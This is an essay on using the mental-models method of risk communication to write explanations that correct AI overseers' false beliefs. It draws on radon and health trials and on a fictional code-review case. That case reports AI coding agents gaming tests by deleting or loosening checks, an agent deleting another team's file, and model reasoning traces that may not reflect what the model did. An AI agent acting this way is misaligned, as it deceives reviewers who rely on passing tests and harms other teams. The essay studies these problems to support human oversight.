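# Designing explanations that correct overseers' mistaken mental models of AI systems

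## Overseers, their mental models of AI, and calibrated trust

In human oversight of AI, a person called an overseer watches an AI system and decides whether to accept, check, correct or stop what it does. Overseers rarely have time to redo the system's work, so they rely on their beliefs about what it is good at, when it fails and what its scores mean. Some of these beliefs are false, and a false belief can lead an overseer to pay attention to the wrong things.

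According to Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, most research on explaining AI concentrates on technical methods and often overlooks how the people receiving the explanations think and decide. One method from risk communication, the study of how to inform people about hazards, is to find out what experts know and what the audience believes, then write only what closes the gaps that matter to the audience's decisions. An explanation written this way targets a known mistake in the audience's beliefs. Experiments that measure the right thing can test whether it leads to better oversight than a general explanation written without asking what readers believe.

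### Who oversees, and what they decide

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into monitoring (watching the system's operation and outputs) and intervening (correcting an output, halting a process or escalating a case). Its example is a tool that analyses head CT scans for acute bleeding, highlights suspect regions and estimates the probability of haemorrhage. The clinician must decide, for one patient and often in a hurry, whether to accept that estimate. A missed bleed delays treatment, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary medical intervention. A senior radiologist may also audit diagnoses, and a safety officer may watch for drift, a gradual change in the tool's performance. All three oversee the same tool but make different decisions, so they need to know different things about it.

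The same goes for overseers outside medicine. A developer reviewing code written by an AI agent decides whether to merge it, test it further, rewrite it, or stop the agent. An official checking automated decisions on benefit claims decides whether to let a refusal stand, examine the file, or reverse the decision. The EU's data protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), counts such checking as effective only if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for instance by preventing harm, so an official who signs off every refusal unread would not meet that standard.

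An overseer who can't check everything has to choose what to check, and that choice depends on where they believe the system fails. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which experts from psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with strategies that used some knowledge of the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had wrongly awarded. This was a small qualitative study of what overseers wanted, and it did not establish that these strategies catch more errors.

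### Mental models

That picture is part of the overseer's mental model, a term from cognitive psychology for a person's beliefs about how a system works, which the person uses to predict what it will do. A mental model can be crude and still be useful. A clinician can oversee the CT tool without understanding neural networks, but does need to know which bleeds it tends to miss.

Suppose the tool often misses thin bleeds that lie against the skull and gives those scans low scores, but a clinician believes that a low score rules out any kind of bleed. A patient comes in with a headache after a fall, and the scan scores 3%. The clinician skips the second reading and sends the patient home with a bleed. The clinician reasoned correctly from a false belief about the tool. A general warning that AI makes mistakes would not have corrected that belief. At best, it would have prompted a second look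 at every scan, including the great majority on which a low score is trustworthy. The clinician needed a one-sentence explanation that a low score is weak evidence against a thin bleed along the skull.

Researchers can't observe a mental model directly, so they have to infer it. In *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA, Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) saw promise in asking people to predict what an AI will conclude and interviewing them afterwards. Fidelity is the share of predictions that match the AI's output, whether or not that output is right. High fidelity is therefore not enough for oversight, because someone may know that a tool will report "no bleed" on a scan without knowing whether there is a bleed.

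### Two things called explanation

People use the word "explanation" both for an account of how a system behaves and why, and for an argument that a particular answer is right. Martens and colleagues illustrate the difference with a refused loan. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is a question about the system, answered by describing which inputs the model used and how it used them. "Why am I not credit-worthy?" is a question about the applicant's finances. The two answers can differ because a model may predict well from proxies that don't affect whether anyone repays a loan.

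Modern AI agents often produce the second kind of explanation, returning an answer with an account of the steps they supposedly took to reach it, such as considering criteria, comparing sources and making checks. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls this account a procedural trace and points out that it may not faithfully record what the model did. In the paper's experiment on auditing restaurant recommendations, every trace contained reasons for the recommendation shown, even when the recommendation was wrong.

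An argument can help an overseer with the case in hand if the overseer can check its steps. An account of the system's behaviour still applies in later cases, including those where the system gives a good argument for a bad answer. Correcting a mental model therefore mostly requires accounts of behaviour. However, an overseer can mistake such an account for an argument. A highlighted region on a scan shows what drove the score, but a busy clinician may well read it as evidence of a bleed. Martens and colleagues describe how a doctor can follow flawed advice because the explanation fits the doctor's own mental model, even though the AI's model does not. The explanation then leaves the false belief in place and makes the doctor surer of it.

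### Calibrated trust and overreliance

Calibrated trust rises and falls with how reliable the system is in the case at hand. Overreliance is accepting an AI output that is wrong, and the opposite error is rejecting one that is right. An overseer who avoids overreliance by rejecting correct outputs has not become calibrated. Gaube and colleagues call much the same ideal "appropriate reliance", which they describe as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting AI that is working well.

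Because this definition specifies "in the case at hand", trust can be right on average and still be poorly calibrated. Say the CT tool is right on 90% of scans, and a clinician puts 90% confidence in every one of its outputs. That is the right amount of trust on average, but it doesn't help the clinician find the other 10%, because the clinician trusts the tool equally on scans it handles well and scans it handles badly. An explanation could improve calibration without changing average trust, by lowering trust on thin bleeds and raising it elsewhere.

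Questionnaires measure how much people say they trust an AI system, which can differ in either direction from how readily they accept its outputs. A developer may say they deeply distrust an AI agent and then approve its changes without reading them. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between people's skill with AI and what they believe about that skill, which is what self-report captures. It cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which tested performance, and adds that knowing that models make things up is not the same as catching an instance under time pressure. The paper is about competence rather than trust, but the same caution should apply to a trial of explanations. If readers only report more sensible levels of trust afterwards, we don't yet know whether they oversee any better.

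### Measuring an oversight decision

In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed measuring oversight with signal detection theory, a framework psychologists use to study judgements made on uncertain evidence. The error detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that overseers flag as wrong, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that they flag.

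A reviewer might judge 100 outputs, 20 of them wrong, then read an explanation of the system and judge another 100, again with 20 wrong.

| | Before the explanation | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged, of 20 | 8 | 14 |
| Correct outputs flagged, of 80 | 8 | 32 |
| Error detection rate | 40% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 62% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.03 | 0.78 |
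| Criterion (c) | 0.77 | −0.14 |

With the explanation, the reviewer caught 14 errors instead of 8, but false alarms quadrupled. Correct decisions fell from 80 (8 errors flagged and 72 sound outputs passed) to 62 (14 errors flagged and 48 sound outputs passed). Anyone who looked only at the wrong outputs would miss the false alarms and call the explanation a success.

Percent correct mixes up how well people discriminate with how readily they say yes. A reviewer who flagged nothing would also score 80%. The OECS, an open encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of two people in a memory test who are equally good at telling old items from new. One scores 84% and the other 74%, because the second says "old" more readily.

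Signal detection theory separates the two by assuming that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, that the impression is noisy, and that it is stronger on average for outputs that really are wrong. The reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions that wrong and correct outputs make, in standard deviations. In the simplest version, with normally distributed noise of equal size for both kinds of output,

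d′ = z(error detection rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Before the explanation this is z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.253 + 1.282, or about 1.03. Afterwards it is z(0.70) − z(0.40) = 0.524 + 0.253, or about 0.78. The threshold is the criterion, c, which equals minus half the sum of the same two z values. A positive c means reluctance to flag, and a negative one means readiness. Here it dropped from 0.77 to −0.14.

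So the explanation made the reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling errors from correct outputs. Simply telling the reviewer to be more suspicious would have worked slightly better. Had the reviewer kept the original d′ of 1.03 and only lowered the threshold until they flagged 32 correct outputs, the same formula gives 15 or 16 errors caught, not 14.

More suspicion is sometimes worthwhile. The reviewer caught six more errors but raised 24 more false alarms, which is an improvement if a missed error does more than four times as much harm as a false alarm. For a brain haemorrhage it may well. Lowering the threshold would still have caught as many extra errors with fewer false alarms. Results from one reviewer also could not establish that discrimination really fell. If each judgement is independent, the standard error of the change in d′ is about 0.47, nearly twice the change itself.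 The shift in the criterion is almost four times its standard error and much harder to attribute to chance. Trials of explanations need many reviewers or many outputs, and the outputs must include correct ones as well as wrong ones.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in overseers that were themselves language models. Five models accepted or rejected recommendations, with or without a procedural trace, and could always see the evidence against each wrong recommendation. They caught 99.3% of the wrong recommendations without a trace and 100% with the most detailed one. In the most susceptible model, though, rejections of correct recommendations rose from 58% to 96% as the traces grew more elaborate. A study that measured only the errors caught would have missed this increase. The rate barely changed in the two Anthropic models tested. People may well respond differently, and detection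 that starts at 99% has almost no room to improve.

These measures also require knowing which outputs were wrong. That is easy when the error is a planted coding bug. Langer and colleagues extend the approach to unfair outputs, where researchers must first choose a standard of fairness, and a different standard would turn some hits into false alarms.

### What EU law requires

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply a high-risk system so that its overseers can properly understand its relevant capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly, and remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, which the Act calls automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and stop the system safely.

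None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start. The date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, according to the amended text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

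There is no settled way to verify that an overseer "properly understands" a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance testing cannot easily address such requirements. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds the awareness duty hard to enforce and too narrowly aimed at providers, since automation bias also stems from a system's design and the setting in which it is used. Technical standards might eventually supply a test. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the European standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

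## How the mental models method of risk communication works

A provider who wants overseers to understand an AI system has to choose what to tell them from everything its engineers know. Agencies that warn the public about hazards have had the same problem for much longer. The mental models method arose from their failures and is mostly a procedure for choosing what to tell people.

### What the method replaced

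M. Granger Morgan, Baruch Fischhoff, Ann Bostrom and Cynthia Atman developed the method in the 1990s, in work centred on Carnegie Mellon University, as a reaction against the usual way of writing leaflets and warnings. According to *Our Mental Models Approach* (Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues, 2001), a chapter of their book on the method, communicators typically asked technical experts what the public should be told, then passed the draft around staff or an expert committee for approval. These reviewers might know very little about what readers already believed or needed, and when the leaflet failed, its writers could blame the readers.

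Experts are poor judges of what outsiders need. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom (2013), in *Assessing what to address in science communication*, explain that experts tend to assume readers are like themselves and present whatever they find most important and interesting. This works well with colleagues but badly with outsiders, because experts may no longer remember what it was like to be a novice. For example, engineers use "100-year flood" to mean one with a 1% chance of happening in any year, but other people take the phrase to describe something more likely and more predictable. Residents mostly want to know how deep the water will be in the house, and neither the term nor the probability gives them that.

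Fischhoff (1995), in *Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged*, describes how risk managers spent the field's first twenty years repeatedly hoping that one more step would be enough. They concentrated on getting the numbers right, then on telling people the numbers, then on explaining what the numbers meant. He thinks even widely distributed material, such as the US Surgeon General's brochure on AIDS, may leave readers wondering why they are being told this.

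A researcher named Merz chose what to tell patients considering surgery on the carotid artery in the neck by modeling their decision and calculating how much learning about each possible side effect would improve it. Only a few of the many side effects made any practical difference. Fischhoff points out that this approach assumes patients start out knowing nothing and need only a few numbers. Other people want to know how a risky process works because they have to operate equipment or monitor an industrial site. Fischhoff and his colleagues designed the mental models method for these people, and overseers of AI systems are in much the same position.

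### The steps, and what they found about radon

Published accounts divide the method into steps differently. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, a 2023 article by Kara Morgan and Fischhoff in *Issues in Science and Technology*, lists five steps, one of which is comparing the experts with the audience. The review *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* also lists five, but makes the survey a separate step. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom list four. The work is much the same in each account: researchers draw the expert model, interview the audience, survey a larger group, and write and test a draft.

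The expert model is usually an influence diagram, a drawing of factors joined by arrows. An arrow from age to severe COVID-19 means that knowing someone's age should change your prediction of how ill they will get. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001), in *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, stress that no single expert needs to have the whole diagram in mind, and that drawing it can force experts to think systematically about their field. They also warn that experts know far more than the audience needs. The team first settles which decisions it wants to inform, and those decisions determine what goes into the diagram.

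A team can start from a template of how a hazard leads to harm, or list every relevant factor and then work out how they connect. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* combined the two approaches. It also shows that the audience can be professionals with little time. The study used questionnaires, although the method calls for interviews. This shortcut may be tempting with busy overseers too, but a questionnaire doesn't let researchers ask respondents to elaborate on their answers.

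Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the ground into houses and can cause lung cancer, was one of the first subjects of the mental models method. In 1987, experts at the US Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems, according to *Risk Perceptions* (Bostrom, 1997). Public polls from around the same time ranked radon much lower. A homeowner has to decide whether to test the house and, if the level is high, whether to pay for a repair. A simplified diagram for those decisions would have arrows to the indoor radon level from the gas in the soil, cracks in the foundation, and repairs such as a fan that draws the gas out from under the floor. Another arrow would run from the indoor level to the risk of cancer.

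The diagram must be largely finished before the interviews begin, because it determines which topics the interviewer must cover. The interviewer keeps it out of sight. In *Mental Models Interviews*, Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues (2001) want people to talk as much as possible while the interviewer imposes as few ideas and terms as possible. Interviews on global warming in the early 1990s opened with little more than a request to talk about climate change. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recount that people brought up the ozone hole and spray cans but rarely energy use. An opening question about energy would have hidden that omission. The interviewer follows with neutral prompts, such as a request to say more, and leaves pointed questions until last. The interviewer also avoids correcting mistakes along the way, a restraint that subject experts find particularly hard.

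Researchers conduct these interviews with one person at a time, because people in focus groups tend to hold back beliefs that the others don't share. Two people then independently code each transcript against the expert model, marking what the interviewee knows, doesn't know or may have misunderstood. Ten to fifteen interviews often turn up the most common beliefs.

The method uncovered a belief about radon that experts hadn't expected. Issues in Science and Technology reports that people thought radon was a lasting contaminant, like the toxic waste that the US cleans up under its Superfund programme. But half of any quantity of radon decays in about four days, so the air clears soon after a repair keeps new gas out. Someone who thinks a contaminated house stays contaminated has good reason not to test it, because a bad result would bring only worry and a lower sale price. A leaflet of cancer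 statistics would not correct that belief and might make things worse. Bostrom warns that telling people how severe a risk is, without telling them how to control it, can cause undue worry.

Experts' models can have gaps too. In Kenya, food safety experts were promoting a disinfectant dip for poultry carcasses that farmers would not use. Interviews revealed something the experts had not known, that consumers avoided disinfected carcasses because they feared the chemicals. In such a case the team adds the missing factor to the expert model and, if necessary, recruits someone who understands it. It can be hard to tell whether the experts or the laypeople are missing something. Bostrom's example is people who report feeling the electric fields under a power line. She judges this to be probably a misconception rather than a disagreement about circumstances, because although very strong fields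 do produce sensations, people hardly ever encounter fields that strong in daily life.

A dozen interviews can't establish how common a belief is, so a survey follows. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom recommend true-or-false statements, each with a confidence rating from 50% (a guess) to 100% (certain). The ratings help identify confidently held false beliefs to correct and weakly held true beliefs to reinforce. The survey should also record what people do. In one study of HIV, a few interviewees had mistaken ideas about how to use condoms. In the survey, the same mistakes were common even among otherwise knowledgeable people, and those who made them were more likely to have unsafe sex.

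Next the team writes a draft and asks members of the audience to think aloud as they read it. This can reveal sentences that people misunderstand or questions that the draft leaves unanswered. Subject experts check the revised text again, because edits made for clarity may have introduced errors. Finally, the team tests the text on a larger group. In an early example, Bostrom, Atman and colleagues (1994), in *Evaluating Risk Communications*, compared three radon brochures using think-aloud readings, problems for readers to solve and a true-false test that let them express uncertainty. Only controlled trials can establish whether texts written this way do better than others.

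### Which gaps to close

Interviews and surveys produce more gaps than anyone can close in a page. The rule for choosing among them is that a false belief matters only if correcting it would change a decision. One can put Merz's approach as a simple subtraction:

value of a correction = u(what the reader does with it) − u(what the reader would have done without it)

Here u is how good the expected result is for the reader, calculated from the expert model. Correcting a belief has zero value if the reader would do the same thing either way, however wrong the belief was. A homeowner needs to know that radon goes away after a repair, but not its exact half-life. According to Bostrom, some people also believed that radon exposure came mainly from industrial or mining waste. That belief probably matters, because someone who lives far from any mine would see no need to test.

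Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom's version of the rule is to target the most common misunderstandings that affect decisions. But how common a belief is shouldn't be the only criterion. An explanation may need a sentence about a belief that only one reader in fifty holds if acting on it could kill that reader, and it may be able to skip a belief that nearly everyone holds.

Correcting a mistaken belief can also make oversight worse. Suppose a code reviewer opens every test file because they mistakenly believe the agent can't write tests at all. If the explanation corrects only that belief, the reviewer could stop opening the files, which was a useful check. The team writing the explanation therefore has to work out what readers will do after reading the whole text, which is harder than marking each belief right or wrong.

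### A worked case: the reviewer who trusts passing tests

The method carries over to AI with little change, and researchers designing explanations for a fitness app have followed similar steps. In the illustrative case below, the company, its reviewers and all its internal figures are fictional, but the outside measurements of cheating are real.

A company uses a coding agent to maintain its payment software, and 200 developers review the agent's changes. For each change, a reviewer sees the agent's summary, the altered code and a green mark if the automated tests pass. Many reviewers merge the change as soon as they see the green mark, because they believe passing tests show that the task was done.

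Experts on AI agents would disagree. They call the problem reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. Each score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The figure for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

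The reviewer needs to know what share of changes that pass their tests don't do the job, and none of these figures measures that. Gray Swan counts several kinds of cheating, including tampering with the scorer, which would produce a false pass. In another case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. A test of the agent's own code might never reveal the deletion.

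Some behaviour that invalidates an evaluation may be harmless in ordinary work. NIST, the US standards institute, describes agents that solve a test task using information they weren't supposed to have. But if an agent at this company finds an already published fix that works, the reviewer may be happy with it.

The measured rates may also be too low. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used an automated monitor to find cheating in cybersecurity tests and treats its results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. Efroni avoids this problem by using tasks with planted shortcuts that software can reliably detect, but an agent may still find shortcuts that nobody planted. The expert model of an AI agent is therefore less certain than the one for radon. It can supply the factors and the direction of each arrow here, while the company's own records supply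 the numbers.

#### The diagram

Each row of the table below is one arrow, or two that share a reason.

| Knowing this... | ...should change your prediction of this | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Task done | Tests pass | Working code usually passes |
| Coverage: how much of the request the tests check | Tests pass | Unfinished work can pass thin tests |
| Tests weakened | Tests pass | A deleted check can't fail |
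| Code fitted to the tests | Tests pass | Code can return the expected answers for the test inputs and fail on all others |
| Agent can edit the tests | Tests weakened | An agent without access can't loosen them |
| Which model the agent runs on | Tests weakened; code fitted to the tests | Cheating rates differ widely between models |
| Tests weakened | Edits in the test files | Weakening a test leaves a trace that the reviewer can open |
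| Task done; damage outside the task | Harm after merging | Either a missing feature or a deleted file can hurt customers |

The reviewer's mental model has only the first of these arrows. In that model, only finished work can turn the mark green, so a green mark proves that the work is finished. In the experts' diagram, four arrows lead to "tests pass", so a pass has several possible explanations and is weaker evidence for any one of them.

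The company's engineers carefully re-examine 100 changes that passed all their tests and find that 6 don't do what the task asked. The agent edited test files in 20 of the 100, usually for good reasons, and those 20 include 4 of the 6 bad changes. A reviewer who knows only that the tests passed should put the chance of a bad change at 6%. The reviewer should raise that estimate to 20% (4 in 20) if the agent edited test files and lower it to 2.5% (2 in 80) if it didn't.

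#### The interviews

The interviewer, who isn't one of the agent's engineers, might work through questions like these with each reviewer:

- "Tell me about the last change from the agent that you reviewed."
- "How did you decide what to do with it?"
- "You mentioned the tests. Can you tell me more about that?" (only if the reviewer did mention them)
- "What does a green mark tell you about a change?"
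- "How might a change turn out badly after you've merged it?"
- "Can you think of a way for a change to pass its tests without doing what you asked for?"

The last question reveals a lot to the reviewer, so the interviewer has to save it for the end. A question such as "Did you know that agents sometimes rewrite the tests?" would be even worse, because the reviewer would learn the answer from it and the interviewer would never find out what the reviewer had believed.

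Nine of twelve reviewers describe green as proof, saying things like "if it's green, it works". Several assume that the agent can't reach the tests. Two have never noticed an edit to a test file, because the review page collapses those files by default. The experts had drawn an arrow from weakened tests to visible edits without checking what reviewers see.

Four reviewers say that when they send a change back, the agent rewrites all of it and they have to start their review again. A reviewer with doubts may therefore merge the change anyway. None of the experts had mentioned this, so the team adds the extra review work caused by sending a change back to the expert model as a new factor.

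Public complaints can suggest other omissions before the interviews start. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents. A language model labelled 622 as destructive actions and 45 as test tampering. Nobody has verified the reports, and the proportions are a poor guide to how often each behaviour occurs, since users are more likely to notice a deleted database than a loosened test. But the large number of destructive actions is a good reason to ask reviewers about damage outside the task.

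#### The survey

All 200 reviewers then judge some statements and rate their confidence.

| Statement | Correct answer | Share who got it wrong | Their average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| If all tests pass, the change does what the task asked | False | 64% | 88% |
| The agent can edit the tests that check its work | True | 51% | 74% |
| The agent runs on the company's own servers | False | 70% | 81% |
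| A failed test usually points to a real fault | True | 8% | 60% |

The review software logs which files people open. Reviewers who got the first statement wrong opened the test files in 9% of their reviews, compared with 38% for the others. This fits the idea that the mistaken belief leads people to skip the check, although experienced reviewers might be better at both judging the statement and checking the tests.

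There is a small risk that people who read a false statement in a survey like this will later remember it as true. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest that giving people the correct answers before they leave may help. Here that would also teach 200 reviewers what the explanation is supposed to teach, so the company should survey one group and keep another for testing the text.

#### Sorting the gaps

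| Gap | Would closing it change a decision? | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers think passing tests show the task was done | Yes, they would look at the test files | Correct it |
| Reviewers think the agent can't edit the tests | Yes, this belief props up the first | Correct it in the same text |
| Reviewers don't know that the page hides test edits | Yes, they can't check what they never see | Tell them where to look, or change the page |
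| Reviewers think the agent runs on the company's servers | Not the decision to merge | Leave it out, and tell whoever decides which data the agent may see |
| Experts didn't know that sending a change back restarts the review | Yes, it discourages reviewers from acting on a doubt | Add it to the expert model and offer a cheaper response |

The explanation leaves out the most common error in the survey, which was about the servers, and addresses the belief about passing tests. A rough calculation supports this choice. If looking through the edits to the test files takes five minutes per change, checking the 20 changes with such edits takes 100 minutes. A reviewer who recognises all 4 bad changes among them spends 25 minutes for each one found. Reading all 100 changes in full, at half an hour each, would take 50 hours to find 6 bad ones, or more than eight hours for each. Fixing a bad change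 in payment software after the merge probably takes more than 25 minutes, but it may or may not take more than eight hours.

The company could also close some of these gaps without explaining anything. Engineers could expand the test files on the review page, or stop the agent from editing existing tests. The restriction would make the reviewers' belief about the agent's access true. Thin tests and code fitted to the tests would remain, so the company would still need an explanation, but its content would change.

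#### The explanation beside a general one

If the company keeps its current setup, the two texts might read as follows.

| General explanation | Targeted explanation |
|---|---|
| The coding agent uses a large language model, which has learned from a very large body of text and code. It plans a task, writes code, runs commands and revises its work in response to the results. It can handle many programming tasks, but like all AI systems it makes mistakes. Its code may contain bugs or security weaknesses, and its summaries may leave things out. It works better with clear instructions. You remain responsible for the code you merge. Please review every change carefully, use your professional judgement and report any unexpected behaviour. | A green mark means the code passed the tests as they stood at the end. It doesn't prove that the agent did what you asked. The agent can edit the tests, and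 now and then it gets a pass by deleting or loosening a check. Before you merge, open the test files, which the review page folds away. Most edits there are fine, because new features need new tests. Look for checks that have gone or become easier to pass. If you find one, restore that file and rerun the tests. You needn't send the whole change back. If the agent left the tests alone, make sure they cover your request. |

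The general explanation is true, but a reviewer who trusts the green mark could agree with every sentence and keep working the same way, because they already think waiting for green is careful review.

The targeted explanation uses the reviewers' own phrase, "green mark", and follows the correction with an action they can take. It omits cheating rates because a reviewer who read that some model cheats in 0.8% of runs might reasonably stop checking, even though that figure comes from other tasks and covers other kinds of cheating. The company's own rate of one in five, for changes with edited tests, would be more useful, but it is based on only 20 changes, too few to rely on. The explanation also barely covers code fitted to the tests, because spotting it requires reading the code closely, so the two bad changes without test edits could still get through.

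#### Testing the draft

The first draft did not include the sentence saying that most edits are fine. While reading it aloud, one reviewer said that from now on he would reject any change that touched a test file. That policy would have caught 4 of the 6 bad changes but also rejected 16 good ones. The team added the sentence, and an engineer confirmed that it was true of this agent. Another reviewer asked how to restore a single file, so the final version would probably need a link to instructions.

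A trial would then give some reviewers the general text and others the targeted one, and have both groups judge changes whose quality the researchers already know. Many of the good changes must include legitimate test edits, so that the researchers can tell better discrimination from mere suspicion of test files. Even if the targeted text clearly worked better, the cause could be the facts it contains that the general one lacks. To test whether the design itself helps, the researchers would need a content-matched control, a text with the same facts about tests, written as an engineer might write it without interviewing anyone.

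The text will also go out of date. If the company moves the agent to a different AI model, the figures from its 100 changes may no longer hold, and an update to the review page could make the line about folded files wrong. A good leaflet about radon can last for decades because radon behaves as it did in the 1990s, but the owner of this explanation would have to check it against the expert model at every upgrade.

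## Trials of the method in health, environmental risk and computer security

Most researchers who use the mental models method don't test what they write with it. A University of Exeter team searched for such tests in February 2014 and published the results in *Risk Analysis* as *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication*. The team found more than 100 papers that applied the method. In 90 of them, the researchers studied what people believed but wrote nothing for them. Only 12 papers tested a finished product, usually a brochure.

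This was a scoping review, a preliminary survey meant to show whether a full systematic review was worthwhile. It included only English-language journal articles, screened by one author, so it could easily have missed unpublished failures. Seven of the 12 studies had at least one of the method's inventors as an author, though the results of these studies were no more favorable than those of the others. Only four studies tested the product on the people it was meant for.

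According to the review, all 12 products had a positive effect on at least some outcomes, but its table shows that four of the studies had no control group. In another study, a German trial by Vogt and Schaefer, readers of a brochure about the contraceptive pill learned from it, but no more than readers of a different brochure did. Five studies reported assigning people at random, and one of those only compared different formats of the same material, which leaves four randomised comparisons between a product of the method and something else.

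| Subject | What the control groups got | Knowledge, compared with controls | Other outcomes, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radon (US, 1994) | An existing brochure, or an unrelated task | Better | More favourable comments on the text |
| Sexually transmitted disease (US, 2004) | A book with the same content, or ordinary brochures | No difference | Safer behaviour and fewer diagnoses, by the participants' own reports |
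| Mobile phone masts (Switzerland, 2011) | A newspaper article, or a text about an abbey | Better | Choices about where to put masts followed the evidence more closely |
| Contraceptive pill (Germany, 2012) | Another brochure | No difference | No difference in attitudes or intentions |

In the phone mast trial, the control group read about an abbey, which would teach them nothing about phone masts, so it was easy to do better than they did. In the two health trials, the control groups received good information on the same subject and learned just as much as the people given materials designed with the method. The radon trial is the clearest case in which such materials taught people more than an existing text did.

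### Radon brochures and the problem of who writes the test

In *Designing Risk Communications*, Atman, Bostrom and colleagues (1994) describe how they used the method to design two brochures about radon. In the companion trial, Bostrom and colleagues randomly assigned undergraduates to read one of these, read an existing brochure, or do an unrelated task. The tests were a recall task, seven multiple-choice questions and 58 true-false statements, some covering what experts thought important and others covering common misconceptions. Students who had read the new brochures knew more. However, the trial measured knowledge rather than behavior, and few undergraduates own a house they could test for radon.

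The improvement may not have come from the choice of facts. In a separate desk comparison with seven other radon brochures, the new ones covered the subject no better but had a clearer structure, so a good editor might have achieved some of the same improvement without the interviews.

The test itself is also a problem, because the researchers who wrote the brochures also wrote the questions. Suppose two brochures contain ten facts each, and five of those facts appear in both. Readers answer 80% of questions correctly when they have read the relevant fact, and 50%, by guessing, when they haven't. On a true-false test of the first brochure's ten facts, its readers score 80%. Readers of the second brochure have seen only five of those facts, so they score 65%. If the questions came from the second brochure instead, the scores would swap, even though both groups had learned the same amount.

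Testing homeowners on the brochure's ten facts is the right test only if those are the facts they need, which the trial is supposed to find out. A fairer test would measure something that the brochure's writers don't write, such as whether people get their homes tested. For AI overseers, it could measure whether they flag wrong outputs and pass correct ones.

### One false belief about power lines

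Read and Morgan (1998), in *The Efficacy of Different Methods for Informing the Public*, tried to correct a single belief, held by most laypeople, that any power line they could see was exposing them to strong magnetic fields. The field around a high-voltage line usually weakens with the square of the distance, so it is a quarter as strong at 100 metres as at 50 metres, and a hundredth as strong at 500 metres.

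According to a summary of Read and Morgan's study, the participants were 112 people at two American universities who had not studied physics beyond high school. The researchers tried several ways of explaining the relationship, using graphics or pictures with varying amounts of text, and gave a control group no instruction. People grasped the point easily, and the choice of explanation made no apparent difference. The useful part of the work was finding out what people misunderstood, because correcting it then didn't require a particularly clever explanation.

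Teachers have long struggled to change people's ideas about physics or probability. Read and Morgan suspect that mistakes about power lines were easier to correct because people had no prior folk theory of how magnetic fields fade that would conflict with the new fact.

The same could be true of beliefs about AI. The code reviewers in the fictional payment company thought that the agent couldn't edit its own tests. They may just have lacked a fact that one plain sentence could supply. Their belief that passing tests prove the work is done might be harder to shift, because it fits a broader picture of how programmers check software, one that served them well when the programmers were human. Read and Morgan's result gives less reason for optimism about correcting that belief. Read and Morgan also measured only whether people understood the effect of distance, so we don't know whether anyone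 worried less or made a different decision as a result.

### A video about sexual health, tested twice

The best-known trial of the method tested *What Could You Do?*, an interactive video for teenage girls. In *Behavioral Decision Research Intervention Reduces Risky Sexual Behavior* (2015), Downs, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, who developed the video, explain how interviews shaped it. Most of the young women they interviewed could not identify any moment leading up to sex when they had a choice. A common worry was that condoms are pointless because they don't reduce the risk to zero. Interviewees knew a fair amount about HIV but tended to rely on that knowledge when describing other infections.

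A leaflet about infections would have addressed only the last of these gaps. The video dramatises situations that often lead to sex, and stops at moments such as a kiss or a suggestion to go somewhere alone so the viewer can choose what the character does next. If she chooses a way of resisting, the video pauses for 30 seconds so she can rehearse what she would do herself.

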